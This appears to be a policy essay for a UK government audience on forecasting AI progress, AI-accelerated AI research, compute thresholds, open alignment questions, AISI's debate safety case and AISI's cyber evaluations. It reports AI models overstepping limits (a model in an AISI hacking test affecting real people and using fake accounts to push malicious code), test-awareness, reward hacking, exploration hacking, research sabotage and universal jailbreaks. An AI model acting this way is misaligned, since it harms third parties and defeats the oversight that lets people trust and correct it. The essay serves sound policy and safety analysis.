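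METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, instead estimates the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length used to double every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, so it grew about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

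*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by three METR researchers, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The result is striking, but it covers only one company, and the steeper line spans less than a year. A pseudonymous commenter suggests in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to make pretraining runs larger for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of stored-up research at once. If so, the steep line mostly reflects a company catching up, and it should flatten out. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI has admitted that its test set is small.

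### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest uncertainty in any forecast is how far AI will speed up its own development. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. METR had unusually good access to evidence about this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

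METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, so Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement.

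If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who was not involved in the Anthropic study, works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes two to three times.
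2. Researchers improve efficiency by thinking of ideas and by running experiments, which need computation of their own. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a tenfold speed-up.

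When asked informally, Anthropic staff estimated a speed-up of about twelve times. The match is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks this kind of reasoning overstates AI's contribution, because a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test will also buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, counting only research computation. To treble progress with labour alone, a company would need more than seven times the labour. If it also trebles its research computation, trebling the labour is enough. With this adjustment, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli adds that this favours rules restricting the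 computation companies use for research. A limit on the size of single training runs could leave much of this computation unrestricted, because a company can divide its research among many small experiments.

Another sceptic, nostalgebraist, doubts that AI assistance caused the change at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents weren't good enough for anyone to credit them. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does, and it would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies. Outsiders cannot settle the question because METR relied partly on evidence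 that it could not publish. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence about why.

What happens next depends on the cause. A company that is catching up will slow down once it has caught up. But if AI is responsible, better models will do more of the research and produce still better models. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of that process reaches superintelligence within a year. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February, has AI carrying out 99% of AI research and development only in about 2032. Kwa and Cotra were not forecasting quite the same thing, but a government would plan very differently for 2027 than for 2032.

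### What happens to a compute threshold

Several laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The usefulness of such a threshold depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take only 10^26/g^t after t years. A threshold that stays at 10^26 will miss new models with that ability.

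Estimating g is harder than doing the calculation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes g about 2.8, or roughly 3. METR saw newer estimates inside Anthropic but could not publish them. Cotra's reasoning gives a rough substitute. If efficiency now improves two to three times as fast as before, g rises from 3 to between 3^2 = 9 and 3^3 = 27.

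| Operations needed for the same ability | g = 3 | g = 9 | g = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^21 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10^23 operations in 2022. With g at 9, an ability that only the largest companies can afford today would need less than a quarter of Chinchilla's compute within three years. The two higher values are only illustrations. They combine an old estimate for the whole field with a recent one for a single company, and the current pace may not last.

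Prices would give the wrong value for g. The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen quickly, but partly because chips have become cheaper and sellers compete. A developer can even use more computation to train a small model that is cheaper to run, so that the price falls while the training computation rises.

A fixed threshold will continue to cover the leading companies' newest models, because those companies keep using more computation. But it won't reliably control a particular ability, because smaller developers will eventually reach that ability with less computation than the threshold. In 2023 Conjecture proposed lowering thresholds as algorithms improved, which requires someone to keep measuring g. If a law divided its threshold by three each year when g was actually nine, the threshold would be 27 times too high after three years.

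### Whether a taskforce should do this research

The best argument for public research is that companies hold the important data and choose what to publish. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a confidential version that the pace had plausibly more than doubled, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

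Anthropic at least let outsiders examine the evidence, but it then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A minister who reads only what companies publish will therefore know less than the companies do.

Independent forecasters have not done very well either. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who excel in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. These results are weak grounds for ministers to rely on company forecasts, because 18 months of unusually fast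 progress makes anyone who expected it look more accurate, and company leaders have products and shares to sell. A better lesson is that forecasters need the internal data that company leaders see.

A taskforce doesn't need to train frontier models to do research in this area, although critics of public research object first that it can't afford to. Hoffmann's team fitted its law to more than 400 models, all smaller than Chinchilla, and Ivanov used models that other people had trained. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. But small experiments can't reveal what the largest training runs will do, so a taskforce would still depend on company data for the most important questions.

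The results may also be out of date when they arrive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that measurement is becoming more difficult too. This is a good reason not to spend two years on one large study, but a weaker objection to a forecast that the same small team revises every few months. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the public finances in this way, and its work is useful to ministers even though the forecasts are often wrong.

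A more serious worry is that the findings could speed up development. Hoffmann's paper showed developers that they had been making models too large for their data, and any competitor could apply the lesson. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give rivals a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. A taskforce could reduce the danger by studying company data in confidence, publishing its forecast with a range of uncertainty, and showing the evidence only to ministers and perhaps a parliamentary committee in private. The public would then have to take much of the forecast on trust, as it now does with METR's.

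METR also does much of this work already. It raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, and AISI is one of its partners. A taskforce would add little by repeating METR's studies, but could add more by examining what METR could not access. During the Anthropic assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, and METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. AISI also relies on voluntary access. Until Britain can demand information as the European AI Office does, AISI could at least copy METR's practice of publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

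## Fundamental questions about alignment

A minister who knew exactly what the next models could do would still not know what they would try to do. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software helps the bank if it reports them, and endangers it if it exploits them to finish some other task. Alignment researchers want to predict which of these a model will do, but they cannot yet because three basic questions remain unanswered.

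### Whether training produces the intended goals

Nobody knows how to write a goal directly into a model, so developers reward behaviour they can observe. Suppose one version of a model has the goal of helping its users and another has the goal of getting good marks from whoever is checking. If both behave identically in every situation the developers check, they earn identical rewards, so the rewards do not favour the helpful version. It is therefore an open question whether training produces the goals developers intend or only behaviour that looks right when checked.

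*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways alignment can fail. In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, if they reward a model for writing programs that pass certain tests, the model can learn to cheat on the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the model learns a different goal that also fits the training situations, and the difference shows only in new situations. Experts disagree about how likely either failure is to produce a model with seriously dangerous goals.

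An incident that AISI reported in August 2026 shows how hard it is to infer goals from behaviour. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

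Newer models behaved better in tests. Anthropic and AISI both investigated, and they disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models recognised that they were being tested. Better training should also improve behaviour in ordinary use, but if the models only recognised the test, the results are little evidence of how they behave outside it.

### Whether people can supervise systems that know more than they do

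Rewarding the right behaviour assumes that a person can recognise it. Almost anyone can judge a short email, but a person marking a model's research that would have taken an expert two weeks may miss a serious mistake and reward a convincing answer over a correct one. More training of that kind would make the model more convincing without making it more accurate. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving a model accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

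Debate is one proposed solution. Geoffrey Irving, who now works at AISI, suggested it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer can still tell when one debater has exposed the other's mistake. In theory, if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, a judge with little time could get correct answers to problems that would take exponentially long to check directly.

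Real debaters have limited computing power, and the experiments so far are less encouraging. Debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a story that only they have read. Researchers have not extended this result to cases where everyone has the same information, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap because a very capable model's advantage over its supervisor will often be a better understanding of the same facts.

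### Whether evidence from today's models applies to stronger ones

Nearly all the evidence about alignment comes from models that already exist. A method might work on them only because they are not clever enough to get round it. Stronger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the tests less informative as the risk grows.

Companies still rely on this kind of evidence. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. The report lists limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may know they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a change highlighted in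 a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR's staff reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the quality of the company's argument than about the models.

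When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had also relied on the model's limited capability, along with experience of earlier models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. These are sensible reasons for thinking that a particular model is safe enough, but poor reasons for confidence in a much stronger one, which would be more capable and have no record of its own.

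AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the prime minister much the same on 29 November in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham had the letter published the next day. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI.

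The directors claim that nobody has good evidence on whether current techniques will fail, which is a weaker claim than saying they will, and much easier to defend. The directors run an organisation that researches these techniques, so they have some interest in the work looking urgent. But METR, which has no stake in AISI's budget, found a similar weakness in one company's evidence, and Anthropic itself admits to several of the gaps.

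### A safety case built on debate

AISI's work on debate illustrates what a government gets when it pays for research on these questions. Buhl and her three co-authors, all at AISI, sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch sets out an argument that a developer might one day make and marks where evidence is missing.

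In one scenario, an AI company runs an agent that is slightly better than people at AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by making up results.

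To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debates between two copies of it:

1. One copy, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The other copy, the estimator, says how probable each of these claims is.
3. The debate moves to one of the smaller claims, which the prover breaks down again, and so on until a claim is simple enough for a human to judge. In practice a model trained to imitate human judges would do most of the judging.
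4. Both copies receive rewards according to the result, and training adjusts them.

A complete debate would examine every claim and counterclaim, which would take far too much work. The designers hope that following one line of argument will usually give the same answer, just as a single game of Go is evidence about which player is better even though the players try only a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

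The safety case then needs four claims. In the table, ε′ is the share of answers the agent gets wrong at the end of training, and ε is a slightly higher limit that its error rate must stay under when the company uses the agent.

| Claim | Main assumptions | State of the evidence in the 2025 sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both copies to play close to their best | Ordinary training methods can find such play in a realistic time, and the model does not hold back good strategies | Weak theoretical support for the first assumption, and no reliable way to establish the second |
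| A model that plays close to its best is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | One path gives the same answer as the complete debate, the complete debate finds the truth, judges have no large systematic bias, and small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the answer | Some theory and a promising new debate design for the first assumption. The others are unproven, and the authors leave the evidence for the last one blank |
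| In use, the share of errors stays below ε | The company keeps training the model through debates about its current work | Fairly easy to support if a few errors do little harm |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the agent cannot coordinate them across separate runs | A developer would need a detailed study of how sabotage could happen |

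The largest gap is in the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. To rule out exploration hacking, developers would need evidence that the model is not passing up rewards it could have earned. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas, most of them untested, and expect the solution to need new techniques for looking inside models.

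The second claim faces a problem known from earlier research on debate. A debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side has enough computing power to find. In older versions of the game, a dishonest debater could force a draw this way. AISI's new design aims to make such arguments lose, but it works only when small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. Otherwise the system gives no answer, which is safe, but nobody will want to use it if this happens with most research questions. Splitting up the argument is also risky, because the prover could use one word in two senses in different places, and a judge who sees only the last small claim would not notice.

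To illustrate the fourth claim with invented numbers, suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. An average run then contains one error. If errors happen independently, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a model that wanted to cause harm could make 10 errors in one run out of every ten and none in the rest, which gives the same average. A developer would therefore have to show that errors don't cluster, as well as that the error rate is low. Frequent retraining should help prevent clustering within a run, and resetting the data centre should make it harder for a model to carry a plan over to the next run.

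The same trade-off appears in the mathematics behind the sketch. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the delay before the model is retrained, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T,

up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of the delay before retraining corrects the model, and the second comes from errors that the debates never catch. If the company makes 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Over a long period, then, nearly everything depends on making ε′ small, which nobody yet knows how to do. And if ρ is large, because a single action could be catastrophic, the argument fails at once. Buhl and colleagues think this will probably be so for the most dangerous systems. Their hope is that early systems, used in careful conditions,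 could help to solve the harder case.

They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and no regulator could approve a model based on it. It is useful because it divides the question of whether a superhuman system is safe, which is too broad to tackle directly, into narrower ones that a mathematician or an experimental psychologist could work on.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI researchers are using safety cases properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in established industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is fair when a company writes its safety case shortly before release, but it applies less to AISI's sketch, which identifies the missing research well before anyone builds the system. However,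 the sketch covers only one of the three dangers it names, leaving malicious code and escape from the data centre for later.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds researchers elsewhere. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which the government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, describes as a £15 million global fund. By February 2026, when ministers announced the first awards at a summit in India, other funders had helped raise the total to more than $36.3 million, or £27 million (GovConExec, 2026). The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 each. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment team.

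Applicants had to address one of two challenges set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*. One is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to. The other is to design systems that do not try, and the three open questions belong to this second challenge. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. Many of the rest may have been weak, but a lack of interested researchers seems unlikely to be what limits the field.

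The funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies with a commercial interest in AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $7.5 million, about £5.6 million. That is roughly a fifth of the first round. Canada's contribution supports four Canadian researchers, two of them at the research institute Amii (Amii, 2026).

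The first awards are less than a year old and AISI's website for the project does not yet list any research results, so it is too early to judge whether the fund is working. AISI at first expected to take new applications in summer 2026. It now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it plans other academic grants. Researchers who need several years for a problem, and who have to recruit students, will find it hard to plan around a fund that may not return.

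### The argument for public money

The case for governments to pay for alignment research has four premises:

1. Knowledge of how to align AI systems benefits everyone, whoever pays for it.
2. Companies therefore do too little of this research, or keep the results to themselves.
3. A public body has no product to defend, so it can look for failures and report them freely.
4. Researchers can make progress with the amount of money available.

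If all four are true, governments should pay for some alignment research. How much is a separate matter.

Economists call something a public good if using it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published alignment method fits this description well. Whether it benefits everyone is less certain, because alignment research can also make models more useful and so speed up the race between companies. Training on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn models that only continued text into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Debate might have a similar effect, because a company that could trust an agent to do AI research, like the one in AISI's sketch, would hand over more of its work and move faster.

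A taskforce can partly avoid speeding up AI development by leaving commercially valuable methods to the companies, which will develop them anyway. It could instead fund research on how human judges make mistakes, or on what a test can establish about a model that may recognise it is being tested. Some safety research will still have commercial value. For example, evidence that a model is not holding back in training would also help a company get the most out of it. But companies have so many other ways to make models more useful that a £27 million fund is unlikely to change their pace much. The concern therefore seems more useful for choosing projects than as a reason for governments to stay out.

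An obvious objection to the second premise is that companies already spend heavily on alignment and have the best models to study. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. No government could have done this. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei also argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that a company behind the frontier is far less able to do so.

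The same episode shows the limits of leaving the work to companies. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. Staff found the missing records while preparing material for METR. A company also has a reason to stop early, because it keeps the profit from a release while the public bears much of the harm if something goes badly wrong. It will therefore tend to study alignment until the product is good enough to sell and leave aside the harder questions about future systems. As with scaling, it also decides what others may learn. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. It did not use this right, but Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples, missing from the public version of the report, that lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring. The premise therefore holds best for research far from any product and for results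 that embarrass the company. It is weak for studying how a current model behaves in everyday use, where the companies' data give them an enormous advantage.

Having a product can affect how a company explains its failures. In the exchange that Mowshowitz covers, the campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better. AISI, by contrast, published an account of a test that had gone wrong partly because AISI had chosen to leave internet access on.

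But a public body has other interests to protect. AISI needs companies to keep giving it models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic held one back for the second time in a month. Companies also help to pay for the Alignment Project, and ministers want AI investment in Britain. METR has no product either and isn't part of any government. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a study of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally. So the third premise supports research outside the companies more than it supports research by the state. A government could still pay a charity or a university to do it, as the Alignment Project does. The best reason for a government to employ its own researchers is probably that it may eventually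 give them legal powers of access that no charity could have.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because nobody can show that alignment is solvable. Methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and a perfect solution may not exist. Buhl and colleagues think that gradual progress is possible and worthwhile, but one would expect that of researchers who chose this career. The way they divided the problem is a better defence, because it produces questions that researchers can answer. For example, researchers can prove or disprove that a debate design defeats arguments with hidden flaws, and measure how often judges fall for a well-presented mistake. A negative answer would also be useful, because a government that learned that debate cannot work would know not to accept a safety case that relied on it. Theoretical work of this kind is also cheap, and Cavanaugh and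 Camilleri credit AISI with attracting leading specialists at below private-sector salaries. This does not establish that researchers will succeed, but it supports a modest bet, since the cost is low by the standards of government and success would be worth a great deal.

AI systems may also soon do this research themselves, which would make grants to human researchers look like a waste. AISI's directors told Burnham that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

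Somebody would still have to decide whether to believe the results. An AI system that produced a new alignment method might be mistaken or might deliberately recommend a bad one, and the people checking its work would still face the problem of supervising a system that knows more than they do. This is why Buhl and colleagues expect their research to remain useful even if companies automate most alignment work. But the objection does affect which projects a taskforce should fund. If companies hand over most of the research to AI systems in 2028, a grant-funded general theory of alignment finished in 2031 may arrive after an AI system has produced a better one. Methods for checking AI-generated research would have to be ready before the handover, so a taskforce that takes the prospect seriously should fund those first.

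## Testing models as work that serves both aims

Testing models partly spares a taskforce the choice between research and policy, but how far it does so depends on what the testers spend their time on and how long their results stay true. If staff run the same tasks on one model after another, scientists get data on how AI is developing and ministers get evidence about products that companies are about to sell. When AISI published its first collection of test results in December 2025, the UK government called it a "shared evidence base" for government, industry and researchers in a factsheet, and promised that it would inform policy.

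### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought so dangerous in the hands of hackers that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. Governments wanted an independent check, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and AISI had early access to the model.

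Access usually means AISI's staff can send prompts to a version of the model on the company's computers. It may differ from the public version, and the company may have switched off its safeguards for the test. AISI often cannot retrain the model, although somebody who stole it could.

The next step is to choose a threat, such as hacking. AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models on the same tasks. Hacking is also convenient for a government to study because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, can use the findings immediately.

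*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of task AISI used. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest challenges need skills that usually take a person ten years to acquire, but each one tests a single skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to string many steps together. The 32-step corporate attack takes place on a range called The Last Ones and starts after the attacker has got into the network. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves the systems that control physical machinery.

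The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. They allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a range, and it was still improving when it reached the limit. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and instructions, also matters. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks spent improving a scaffold raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a given score with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary one needed. A criminal with a good scaffold could therefore get more out of a model than an official who tests it in a hurry.

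AISI gauges how hard a task is by comparing the model with people. It has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main hacking suite and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. The comparison is weakest for the longest tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that only six tasks take a person eight hours or more and that few people have been timed on them.

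Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could do any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and an average of 22. The next best model averaged 16. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test didn't measure what it could do to the machinery. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

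Testers then report to the developer and to the rest of government. Until the end of 2025, few other people saw the results, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. For Mythos Preview, AISI also published its findings and advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Anthropic still decided whether to release the model.

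### Harder tests and faster progress

The April result was out of date within weeks. Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones twice as often and also solved Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April version on The Last Ones. That gives some support to the sceptics' view that Mythos Preview was not uniquely capable, but little to their view that people could relax.

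AISI also measures the pace of progress by estimating the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model moved the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find its limit. It did so under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low partly because success rates without it are too high to measure.

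AISI responded with a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness planted for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Half of the runs took less than about 15 hours, and a typical run cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

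| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

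AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the public version would not behave the same way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. These qualifications are serious, but they do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor did not.

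### Findings beyond hacking

The trends report covers more than 30 models released up to October 2025. Much of it is now too old to describe the frontier, though the methods and some of the broader findings have lasted better than the scores.

AISI wrote more than 280 open questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat those scores by up to 60%. Knowing facts is not enough to grow a virus, so AISI also ran an experiment with non-experts. The odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In other studies, novices with a model's help succeeded at difficult laboratory work. This kind of experiment is slow and expensive, but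 its results are much closer than quiz scores to what a minister wants to know.

AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Getting answers about biological weapons took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Across models, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

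That conclusion is as close to fundamental knowledge as anything in the report. It holds for many models, and it gives ministers reason not to expect the problem to go away as models improve. AISI could reach it only because it had tested many systems in a comparable way, whereas a single test of one model would have supported only a warning to one company.

### What people did with the results

The quickest decisions concerned defence. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told British organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Organisations can start on this without waiting for Parliament, and it is sensible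 even if the result exaggerates the danger.

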